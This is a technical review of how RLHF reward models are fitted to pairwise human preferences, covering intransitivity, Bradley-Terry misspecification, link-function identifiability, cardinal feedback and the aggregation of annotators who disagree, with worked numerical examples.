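Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* that evidence consistently shows human preferences are intransitive. The three works they cite date from 1954 to 1970, so none of them concerns answers from a language model. No one seems to have published how often people's preferences form cycles when they compare responses to the same prompt.

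The usual datasets can hardly reveal a preference cycle, because finding one takes three comparisons among three responses, and most responses appear in only one comparison. InstructGPT's annotators judged several responses to each prompt, but they ranked them, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

The closest human evidence comes from votes in Chatbot Arena. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) analyzed some of these votes and found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model more than half the time. This made it a Condorcet winner, although the votes violated some stricter forms of transitivity. The result compares whole models across many prompts. Because one model may be better at code and another at poetry, pooling the votes can create cycles that don't occur on any single prompt or hide ones that do.

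Researchers have measured cycles more directly in the choices of language models. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) asked three models from 2024 and 2025 to judge long answers to questions. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of tests, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. Each test requires two choices that form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so a judge choosing at random would violate transitivity half the time. All three models did far better, but their rates differ threefold, so it is risky to guess a human rate from any of them.

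In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between jokes, between people in a car-crash dilemma, between cities by population and between isotopes by half-life. They tested whether the choices obeyed strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Choices always obey this rule if they come from one fixed score per item plus independent, identically distributed noise. Nearly every combination of model and task violated the rule by more than sampling noise would explain, even with the wording and presentation order held fixed.

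Some violations of this rule were cycles, though a violation need not be one. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. DeepSeek-R1 14B was also inconsistent on factual questions. Its choices about city populations fitted a mixture of rankings, some of which placed Denver third, while the most common placed it 41st. Intransitive choices can therefore come from patchy knowledge as well as conflicting values, which matters to developers who use language models in place of human annotators.

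### Matching the choice probabilities

Bradley-Terry rewards cannot represent some sets of choices, even ones with no cycles. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Each reward gap must be log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.847. The gap between A and C must then be about 1.695, so A must beat C about 84.5% of the time. If A beats C only 70% of the time, the majority choices still give the order A, B, C, but no Bradley-Terry rewards produce all three percentages.

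Changing the link function does not help. A's reward is further above C's than above B's, so any link function that always rises with the reward gap gives A a higher win rate against C than against B. If A instead beat C 80% of the time, a link function flatter than the logistic could fit all three percentages.

Random answering can produce the 70% pattern even when annotators agree. Suppose every annotator ranks A best and C worst, but answers at random 60% of the time. The better response in any pair wins half of the random answers and all of the others, which is 30% plus 40%, or 70% of the total. Although the annotators share a consistent ranking, the Bradley-Terry model is still wrong about their choices.

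*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the general rule that Bradley-Terry rewards exist exactly when the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of compared responses. In the example, the sum is 0.847 + 0.847 − 0.847 = 0.847, so no such rewards exist.

Xing applied this rule to 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log-odds that no rewards can reproduce made up 4.2% of their total squared size. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would produce a share as large as 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model is therefore false for these votes, but not by much. After a correction for noise, the best-fitting rewards lost about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, where a fair coin toss carries one bit.

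Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between closely related models are more one-sided than the models' scores predict. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, although their results against common opponents implied 60.3%. For different versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted, or 1.21 times when the analysis included all ties. A likely explanation is that similar answers share most of their features, so the choice depends on the few that differ. Correcting for the effect hardly changed the order of the leaderboard.

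RLHF often compares two samples from the same model, which are even more alike. If the effect carries over to reward models, they will exaggerate the gaps between such samples. In an older set of human judgments on summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found log-odds 1.17 times as large for two summaries from the same model, but the effect did not appear in the training part of the data alone. They leave open whether it carries over, because a reward model scores single responses rather than whole models, as a leaderboard does.

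### When the Bradley-Terry model holds

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the recorded data instead of assuming a hidden reward. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a record contains prompt x, winner y and loser y′. They prove that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly when there is a positive function h such that, for every compared pair:

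P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

The left-hand side is the odds that y beats y′. For a reward to represent the choices, these odds must equal the ratio h(y)/h(y′), where h assigns a positive number to each response. The reward is then log h.

They also prove that this happens whenever the winner and the loser are independent draws for each prompt. If p₊(y|x) is the probability of drawing y as the winner and p₋(y|x) is the probability of drawing it as the loser, the reward is log(p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)). For example, suppose the draws have these probabilities:

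| Response | Chance of being drawn as winner | Chance of being drawn as loser | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| C | 10% | 50% | 0.2 |

A beats B in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of records and loses to B in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. The odds of A beating B are therefore 3 to 1, which is the ratio for A divided by the ratio for B. The odds of B beating C are 5 to 1, and the odds of A beating C are 15 to 1, the product of the other two odds, as the Bradley-Terry model requires.

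Developers can create such data by taking every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one. The Bradley-Terry model then holds perfectly, even though nobody has judged any responses. The reward measures how much more typical a response is of the strong model than of the weak one, so it also favors the strong model's mannerisms. Human choices can have a similar problem. Xing shows that if annotators' liking for a familiar format adds a fixed bonus to each response, the Bradley-Terry model fits just as well, and the bonus becomes part of the reward. A perfect fit therefore doesn't prove that the reward measures what developers want.

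The converse of the independence theorem is weaker. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, some pair of independent draws would give the same choice probabilities, but the actual data need not come from such draws. When an annotator picks between two samples, the winner and the loser are usually dependent, even if the choice follows the model. Strong dependence therefore doesn't prove the model wrong, but Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating it as a warning, for instance when someone writes the winner by editing the loser.

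*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a direct test of whether comparisons fit that model. The test works under roughly the same conditions as estimating a separate score for each item. RLHF data rarely meet those conditions because they include so few comparisons per response.

### What the fit finds when no reward matches

Developers fit the Bradley-Terry model whether or not human choices follow it. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of KL divergences. Each divergence measures how far the predicted choice probability for a pair is from the real one, and is weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, fitting therefore gives the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities for the pairs that annotators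 compared.

In the example where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time, suppose annotators compare every pair equally often. The fitted rewards then rank A, B and C correctly, with gaps of 0.576 between A and B and between B and C, but they predict win rates of 64%, 64% and 76% instead of 70% for each pair.

The result is worse for a symmetric cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. All three responses have the same overall record, so the fit gives them equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair, as if annotators were indifferent, when they have a clear preference in each. The fit loses 0.12 bits per comparison, about 90 times the loss that Xing estimated for Chatbot Arena. A policy optimised on these rewards would keep the three responses in the same proportions as the reference policy.

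Suppose annotators with these cyclic preferences never compare A with C. The fit matches the other two pairs perfectly but predicts that A beats C 84.5% of the time, when C actually beats A 70% of the time. Leaving out this one pair changes the fitted rewards from three equal values to a clear ranking, even though the annotators and the formula are the same.

The fit can reverse a majority even when there is no cycle. In an example from Xing, A beats both B and C 59.9% of the time, and B beats C 88.1% of the time. This could happen if C's faults are obvious but A's advantages take effort to notice. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. B ranks above A because the fit has to match each response's average win rate, which is 64.1% for B and 59.9% for A. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) also reports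 that fitted rewards can contradict majorities when every pair has the same number of comparisons. The theorem about cycles guarantees that a reward matching the majorities exists, but fitting the Bradley-Terry model may not find it.

Such reversals can be avoided. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy proved that suitably reweighting the loss makes the fit respect majorities, and Xiao and colleagues proved that RLHF respects them without reweighting if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But the majority for each pair is then one person's vote, which may not be what most people would choose. Sun and colleagues propose training reward models to rank responses correctly, without requiring accurate probabilities. This suits a developer who only wants to pick the best of several responses, but RLHF also depends on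 the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

More data does not remove the error that arises when choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of choices with the same nearest Bradley-Terry rewards, one that followed the model and one that did not. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted rewards were close to the nearest rewards in both cases, but the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the model held and 6.6 points when it did not. Ye and colleagues propose a correction that makes the fitted reward less noisy, but it converges to the same rewards as the ordinary fit and so does not remove this error.

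In practice, a wrong formula may not be the main limit on reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight reward models using only the Bradley-Terry loss, and the best of them led the open reward models on seven benchmarks. They credit this to carefully selecting the data. For variants of one older 27-billion-parameter reward model, alternative loss functions brought no consistent gains. These benchmarks mostly measure whether the better response gets the higher score, so the results are mainly evidence about how well the models rank responses.

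### Margin and connectivity

Even when the Bradley-Terry model holds, a reward fitted to limited data can put responses in the wrong order. Pukdee and colleagues trace the accuracy of the order to two properties. The margin is the size of the true reward gap between two responses, and an estimate can only reverse their order if its error is at least that large. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs determine the rewards of the responses that developers will test:

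connectivity = the smallest value, over candidate rewards f and g, of E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g)

Δf is the difference between the values f gives to the two responses in a pair. The numerator is an average over the pairs that annotators compared, and the denominator is the variance of f over test responses to the same prompt. When connectivity is close to zero, two candidate rewards can agree on nearly every compared pair and still disagree about the test responses.

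For example, suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, so connectivity is zero. If each response's score is fitted independently, adding 10 to the scores of A and B leaves the predictions for the data unchanged but raises A by 10 relative to C. A neural network can do better because it infers each score partly from similar responses.

If the true reward is among the candidates, the average squared error in the gaps is at most a complexity term divided by connectivity, up to a constant factor. The complexity term depends on how flexible the reward model is, and it shrinks as comparisons accumulate. This leads to a bound on the share of test pairs in the right order, for any threshold k above zero:

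accuracy ≥ P(margin ≥ k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

D is a constant. To see how the bound works, suppose 90% of pairs have a margin of at least 1 and the average squared error is 0.04. At most 4% of pairs can then have an error of 1 or more, so the reward orders at least 86% of pairs correctly.

In simulations, spacing the true rewards evenly without changing their order made them easier to learn from small samples. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues then trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four real datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions.

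| Training data | Average margin of the learned reward | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety, which may explain their weak connection to general instructions. SHP did better than both despite its smaller margins. But there are only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. One of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models also supplied the correct answers in the test, so the accuracy column measures agreement with another reward model, which may differ from agreement with people.

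Connectivity can also fall during RLHF, as the policy moves away from the kinds of responses annotators compared. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy can help, but only if they cover the differences the reward model still has to learn.

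## What comparisons leave undetermined about a reward

Suppose a single reward generates annotators' choices, and developers have unlimited comparisons, so they know exactly how often each response to a prompt beats each other response. A feature of the reward is identifiable if only one value of it fits these win rates. The link function converts the gap between two responses' rewards into a win rate. If developers know this function, and it always rises with the gap, they can invert it to recover each gap from the win rate.

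If the link function is known, comparisons identify the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, as long as a chain of comparisons connects the responses. Without such a chain, several rewards can fit equally well, and *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* points out that the DPO loss can have several minimisers for the same reason. Even with a chain, comparisons don't determine the constant that can be added to all the rewards for a prompt. Developers also don't know the true link function, and they have to assume that it is the same for all prompts.

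### A constant for every prompt

Annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so the reward's zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding any function C(x) of the prompt to the reward leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Developers could add 100 to the reward of every answer to a tax question and subtract 100 from the reward of every poem about spring, and no comparison between responses to the same prompt would show the change.

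Adding a constant C(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the optimal policy in RLHF, because it multiplies each response's weight exp(r(x, y)/β) by the same factor, which dividing by Z(x) removes. The constants matter when someone compares scores across prompts. For example, a developer who discards every training example that scores below 2 may remove whole topics instead of bad answers. The reward model returns a definite number for every response, but the constants in those numbers come from the network's design and training, and annotators' choices give no evidence for them.

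If annotators also compared responses to different prompts, and these choices followed the same formula as the others, only one constant would remain for the whole reward rather than one for each prompt. Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons for another reason. They assume that annotators make fewer mistakes when two responses are further apart in reward, and they prove, for a broad class of reward distributions, that responses to different prompts are further apart on average. But it is less clear what the annotators would be judging. Someone who prefers a decent answer about chest pain to an excellent limerick may be comparing the topics, and the fitted reward would then include the appeal of the prompt.

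### How the link function sets the gaps

Different link functions turn the same win rates into different reward gaps:

| Link function | Gap at 70% | Gap at 90% | Gap at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.85 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Standard normal | 0.52 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Linear (win rate = 1/2 + gap/2) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Part of the difference between the links is only a choice of unit, but the proportions also differ. The gap at 99% is 5.4 times the gap at 70% under the logistic link, 4.4 times under the normal link and 2.45 times under the linear link.

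A third comparison can test the link, because gaps have to add up. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. The logistic gaps sum to 3.04, so A should beat C 95.5% of the time. The normal gaps sum to 1.81, which gives 96.5%. The linear gaps sum to 1.2, so A should always beat C, because any gap of 1 or more means a certain win under that link.

If the logistic link is correct, about a hundred judgments of A against C would be enough to rule out the linear one, because C would almost certainly win at least once. Distinguishing the logistic link from the normal one takes about 5,300 judgments of each of the three pairs, for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) notes that these two links usually produce very similar fits in practice.

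RLHF datasets rarely contain all three comparisons, let alone thousands of judgments of each. A failed test would also be ambiguous, since the link could be wrong or the choices might not reflect a fixed reward.

### When an unknown link hides the best policy

Errors in the reward gaps matter only if they change which policy is best, and Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that they can. Their algorithm for learning from comparisons relies on three conditions: the learner knows the link, equal rewards give a 50% win rate, and the link's slope stays above some positive number across all possible gaps. Two of their lemmas show why the learner must know the link and why its slope must be bounded from below.

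If the learner doesn't know the link, the best policy can be impossible to determine, even with only two candidate links and perfect knowledge of the choice probabilities (Lemma 2). The proof is an example in which A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 90.3% of the time. The logistic link fits these win rates with rewards of 0.847 for A, 0 for B and −1.386 for C. A piecewise-linear link, with a slope of 1 up to a reward gap of 0.3 and 0.516 beyond it, fits them with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Because both links fit all three win rates, the third comparison cannot distinguish them.

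Suppose the learner must choose between B for certain and a gamble with a 61% chance of A and a 39% chance of C. With the logistic rewards, the gamble is worth 0.61 × 0.847 − 0.39 × 1.386 = −0.024, so B is better. With the other rewards, it is worth 0.61 × 0.2 − 0.39 × 0.3 = 0.005, so the gamble is better. The published proof reverses the two probabilities, which makes B better under both rewards, but swapping them fixes the proof.

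The two rewards in this example lead to different choices only if the gamble's chance of A is between 60% and 62.1%, and the wrong choice is only slightly worse than the right one. The lemma therefore shows that the best policy is not always identifiable, but it doesn't show that an unknown link usually leads to a much worse policy.

The example also depends on the learner being unable to always choose A. A language model that could respond freely to each prompt would always give A, which is best under any link function that increases with the reward gap. The problem still arises in RLHF because the KL penalty spreads the policy's probability over several responses, and because training that improves one answer can make another worse.

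The best policy can also be impossible to determine if the link's slope has no positive lower limit (Lemma 3). The proof uses annotators who never make mistakes, so the link is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 when the gap changes sign and is flat everywhere else. If A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, then rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit the comparisons perfectly, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. A fifty-fifty gamble between A and C is worth −0.25 under the first set and 0.25 under the second, so the comparisons don't determine whether the gamble is better than B, even if the link is known.

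Annotators' mistakes therefore give information about the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) also conclude that choices with logistic noise reveal the sizes of the gaps in reward, while choices without noise reveal only the order of the options. This depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

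If the link is nearly flat but still rising, a developer with unlimited data can still recover the reward gap from the win rate. With real data, large gaps are hard to measure because a small error in the win rate becomes a large error in the gap. Under the logistic link, the gap grows by only 0.04 as the win rate goes from 50% to 51%, but by 2.3 as it goes from 99% to 99.9%. Sun and colleagues therefore advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. This advice is in tension with their argument for comparing responses across prompts, which is that larger gaps make the choices more reliable.

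Lemma 2 is also limited, because its example contains only three responses. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves that a rich enough set of comparisons determines the relative sizes of the gaps even if nobody knows the link. If A beats B as often as B beats C, the two gaps must be equal under any rising link, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. If the two smaller gaps each give a win rate of 70% and the larger one gives 80%, then an 80% win rate means twice the gap of a 70% win rate. With more finely spaced responses, developers can measure the relative sizes of all gaps this way.

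The data must contain suitable triples across the whole range of gaps, including triples with one very small gap, and the same link must hold for every prompt. Under these conditions, only a constant for each prompt and one common unit remain unknown. RLHF needs neither if developers set a budget for the KL divergence instead of fixing β. They then adjust β until the policy uses up the budget, so doubling every reward doubles β without changing the policy.

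Kallus also tested methods that learn a policy without assuming a particular link. The simulated annotators overlooked small reward differences to varying degrees. In the most extreme setting, the response with the higher reward won only 51% of the time when the gap was 0.5, and 75% when it was 1.5. DPO, which assumes a logistic link, got worse as the true link moved further from logistic, while the best new method led throughout. Results with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model were similar, but they came from four runs, and the rewards treated as true came from another reward model.

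### How much each prompt matters

Training can improve a model's answers to some prompts while making its answers to others worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that ordinary comparisons cannot show which of these trade-offs are worth making. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while a second model makes stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each on two other prompts. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, although the first is far better overall.

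No algorithm can always choose the best available policy if it learns only which response is better on each prompt. For example, one policy may be better on a medical prompt and another on a poetry prompt. Two developers may agree about which response is better on each prompt, while one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. They would supply identical comparisons, however many were collected, so any algorithm must choose the same policy for both and will be wrong for one of them. This can happen even when both developers' preferences are consistent, in the sense that they satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

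The theorem assumes that every label gives the order correctly. It does not cover noisy choices, which can reveal the sizes of the reward gaps. If the Bradley-Terry model holds with the same amount of noise on every prompt, unlimited comparisons determine all the gaps in a common unit, and therefore also determine the trade-offs.

Whitfill and Slocum reply that choice frequencies are a poor measure of importance, because people may reject an obvious spelling mistake as reliably as they reject dangerous medical advice. A more general formula makes the objection precise:

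P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(a(x) · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

The positive number a(x) measures how sharply annotators distinguish between responses to prompt x. Comparisons determine only the product of a(x) and the reward gap between two responses. The Bradley-Terry model sets a(x) to 1 for every prompt. So if people notice spelling mistakes more easily than medical ones, the fitted reward exaggerates the importance of spelling.

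Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples during a DPO run to see whether training involves such trade-offs. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Noisy labels or ordinary generalisation errors may explain some of these increases, so the 27% figure does not directly measure how often helping one prompt harms another.

### Asking how much better a response is

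Whitfill and Slocum propose collecting cardinal feedback, which records how much better one response is than another. Annotators state how much they would pay, out of a fixed total budget, to replace response y with response y′. Developers then fit the reward by minimising the average of this loss, where w is the stated amount:

loss = (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

With unlimited answers covering every prompt and every pair of responses, maximising the fitted reward gives the best available policy. This assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to annotators however much they have already spent. The constant added to the rewards for each prompt and the unit shared by all rewards remain arbitrary, but neither affects which policy is best.

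Five annotators gave monetary amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, and said this took roughly 6–10% longer than simply choosing between the responses. Nobody paid real money, so the amounts may differ from what people would actually pay. Whitfill and Slocum put annotators on a common scale by dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation. If one annotator's prompts were more important than another's, this would shrink that annotator's amounts and could distort the trade-offs.

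Whitfill and Slocum also take the distribution of the amounts as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, because it is more peaked than a logistic distribution and has thinner tails. But the logistic distribution in that model describes the noise in judging a single pair. The distribution of amounts over many pairs also depends on which responses the annotators compared, so its shape is weak evidence for or against the model.

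The most direct experiment used two policies that differed on only three prompts, which made it practical to ask annotators which policy they preferred overall. A version of DPO trained on the stated amounts favoured the preferred policy in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, so training on plain choices was usually enough, but training on amounts did much better in those 48.

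A second experiment used a reward model in place of people. Training on its exact score differences gave a 50% higher average score than training on its choices alone. People can't report these differences exactly, so this result shows what cardinal feedback could achieve at best.

The final experiment trained a chatbot on the human data. The version trained on stated amounts produced the preferred response 51.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary DPO (51.1%). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the cases by the stated amounts, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The version trained on amounts did worse than DPO on differences of style, at 55.6% compared with 66.7%, as expected from a method that gives style less weight. Together, the experiments suggest that stated amounts contain useful information that choices lack, though the gains with real people were modest.

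Developers can also look for signs of preference strength in how annotators answer. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses either agreement among annotators or response times, on the theory that people answer faster when their preference is stronger. It ranks comparisons by apparent strength within groups, such as all the answers from one annotator, so that slow reading isn't mistaken for weak preference. Under suitable assumptions, such a ranking identifies the reward up to an additive constant and a choice of unit. In simulations, the method matched the Bradley-Terry model's performance with 61–83% as much data.

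Speed and agreement may still be poor guides to importance. An annotator can spot a spelling mistake in a second but may need minutes to notice a wrong dose, so these signals are open to the same objection as choice frequencies. As an alternative, Whitfill and Slocum suggest offering annotators lotteries, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't require a link function. In the example from Lemma 2, a developer could ask whether the annotator prefers B to the 61% gamble.

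### Which uses need more than the order

Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether an ambiguity matters. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use, the data are sufficient for that use, even though the true reward is still unknown.

Suppose the reference policy produces three responses equally often, and β = 1. The table compares the optimal RLHF policy with best-of-4 sampling, which draws four responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward.

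| Rewards | Chance of the top response, best of 4 | Chance of the top response, RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 80.2% | 66.5% |
| 10, 11, 12 | 80.2% | 66.5% |
| 0, 1, 4 | 80.2% | 93.6% |

Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward ranks responses, because it returns the top response whenever that response is among the n draws. Adding 10 to every reward does not affect RLHF, but widening the gap between rewards affects it strongly.

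Sun and colleagues argue that reward models need only learn to rank responses, because an increasing transformation of the true reward "won't affect optimization results". This is true for best-of-n sampling and for a learner that is free to choose the single best response to each prompt, but it is false for RLHF with a KL penalty, as the 66.5% and 93.6% show. Their definition of order consistency is also stricter than best-of-n sampling requires, because it covers the order of responses to different prompts, which ordinary comparisons don't determine.

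Fixing a KL budget removes much of the difference between 66.5% and 93.6%. With rewards of 0, 1 and 4, raising β to about 2.3 keeps the policy as close to the reference policy as it was with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and gives the top response a probability of 68.6%. Tuning β can therefore correct most of the effect of a badly spaced reward on a single prompt. It cannot do this across many prompts, because they all share one β, and prompts with exaggerated reward gaps will use too much of the budget.

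The requirements for different uses are therefore:

| Use of the reward | What it must get right |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of n responses | The order within each prompt |
| RLHF with β tuned to a KL budget | The relative sizes of gaps, within and across prompts |
| RLHF with a fixed β | The sizes of gaps, including their unit |
| Choosing between policies that do well on different prompts | The relative sizes of gaps, within and across prompts |
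| Removing responses below a fixed score | The sizes of gaps and the constant for each prompt |

Using only the order of rewards can make RLHF less sensitive to the gaps between them. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each reward with a calibrated score between 0 and 1, similar to a percentile among the reference policy's responses. Any increasing transformation of the original reward leaves this score unchanged, so rewards of 0, 1, 2 and of 0, 1, 4 give the same policy. But percentiles have their own spacing, so a response at the 99th percentile scores only 0.09 more than one at the 90th, even if it is the only correct answer.

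Wang, Nagpal and colleagues choose the spacing between rewards to suit a particular goal. Suppose one response beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With Bradley-Terry rewards and β = 1, RLHF multiplies the odds of producing the second response instead of the first by 10, although a reader might barely notice the difference between them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference answer as the reward, which reduces the factor to 1.01. The unknown constant cancels because each response is compared with a reference answer to the same prompt.

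In experiments, models trained on the transformed rewards were more helpful and more harmless than models trained on the original rewards, according to separate evaluator models. The original and transformed rewards rank responses to each prompt identically, so the ranking can't determine which one to optimise. The choice depends on how much a developer values making a very good answer slightly better, compared with fixing a bad one.

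The gaps between scores also affect how quickly a policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that RLHF is slow if the reward model's scores vary little across the responses the policy produces, no matter how accurately it ranks them. A less accurate reward model can therefore improve a policy faster, and one that works well for one language model may work poorly for another.

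## What one reward model learns from annotators who disagree

Annotators can have different rewards even if each has a stable reward and chooses exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. RLHF fits one reward model to their pooled choices. Researchers who study this problem usually treat the average of people's rewards as the population's true reward.

Suppose 70% of people favour response A by 1, and 30% favour response B by 4. The average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so B is better on average. But the larger group chooses A 73.1% of the time and the smaller group chooses it 1.8% of the time, so A wins 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 1.8% = 51.7% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to these choices scores A about 0.07 higher than B, even with more data.

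The smaller group loses because the link function flattens out. Doubling the strength of their preference for B from 4 to 8 would lower A's win rate by only half a percentage point. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to leave out information that the other students badly need.

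### Ranking by average win rate

With more than two responses, the fitted reward ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average win rate against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for a reward model that can give each response any score and is trained on unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random.

The result holds because, as in Xing's example of a reversed majority, the fit matches each response's predicted average win rate to its actual one. Raising a response's reward always raises its predicted average win rate, so the response with the higher actual rate must have the higher reward. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace this equality to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. They also note that the ranking can fail when the reward model is less flexible.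 A reward that is linear in fixed features can even score a response below one that every annotator considers worse.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count ranks responses in the same order as average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response, under a mild further condition. This assumption about deviations is plausible when disagreement is mostly noise, but it fails in the example of A and B, where the people who depart furthest from the average all favour the same response.

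When people disagree, the ranking can also depend on which responses developers choose to compare. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two groups of equal size:

| Response | Reward for group 1 | Reward for group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

B narrowly beats A when people compare them directly, but A beats C 57.5% of the time and B beats C only 52.0% of the time. Comparisons with C therefore raise A's learned reward relative to B's. If A and B are equally common in the data, raising C's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% makes the reward model rank A first. The average rewards haven't changed, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not correct the order. If everyone shared one Bradley-Terry reward, these proportions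 would not affect the order given unlimited data.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated rewards for the answer options from the survey responses and calculated the Borda ranking under different sampling proportions. The ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top option could change for 136. These are opinion questions with a few fixed answers, so the 20% figure may not apply to responses from a language model.

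Borda count also favours compromises. In another of their examples, one group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. A second group swaps the values for long and short, and a third values only the medium summary, at 1. Across the three equally large groups, the long and short summaries average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1. But the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so the reward model gives it the highest reward. Its lead is only about 0.01, so training on this reward barely moves the policy, whereas training on the average reward would push it away from medium summaries.

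Some developers replace several annotators' choices on a pair with the majority vote. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. This guarantees that a response that beats every other comes first, but it discards even more information about how strongly people feel, since A's 51.7% would count simply as a win.

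### Why anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average

With only two responses, anonymous comparisons give developers a single number, the win rate. If A wins 51.7% of the time, that fits both a population in which B is better by 0.5 on average and one in which everyone favours A by 0.07. Developers cannot tell these populations apart, even with unlimited data and a known link function.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, for any continuous link function and any number of responses. In their simplest proof, they multiply everyone's rewards by a large number and add indifferent people to keep the average the same. Suppose this leaves 0.7% of people favouring A by 100, 0.3% favouring B by 400, and 99% with no preference. B is better by 0.5 on average, but A wins 50.2% of comparisons. As the multiplier grows, every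 win rate approaches 50%.

The same can be done to a population in which A is better on average. An algorithm with a fixed number of comparisons then receives almost the same distribution of answers from both populations, so it cannot rank the responses correctly in both more often than it would by guessing.

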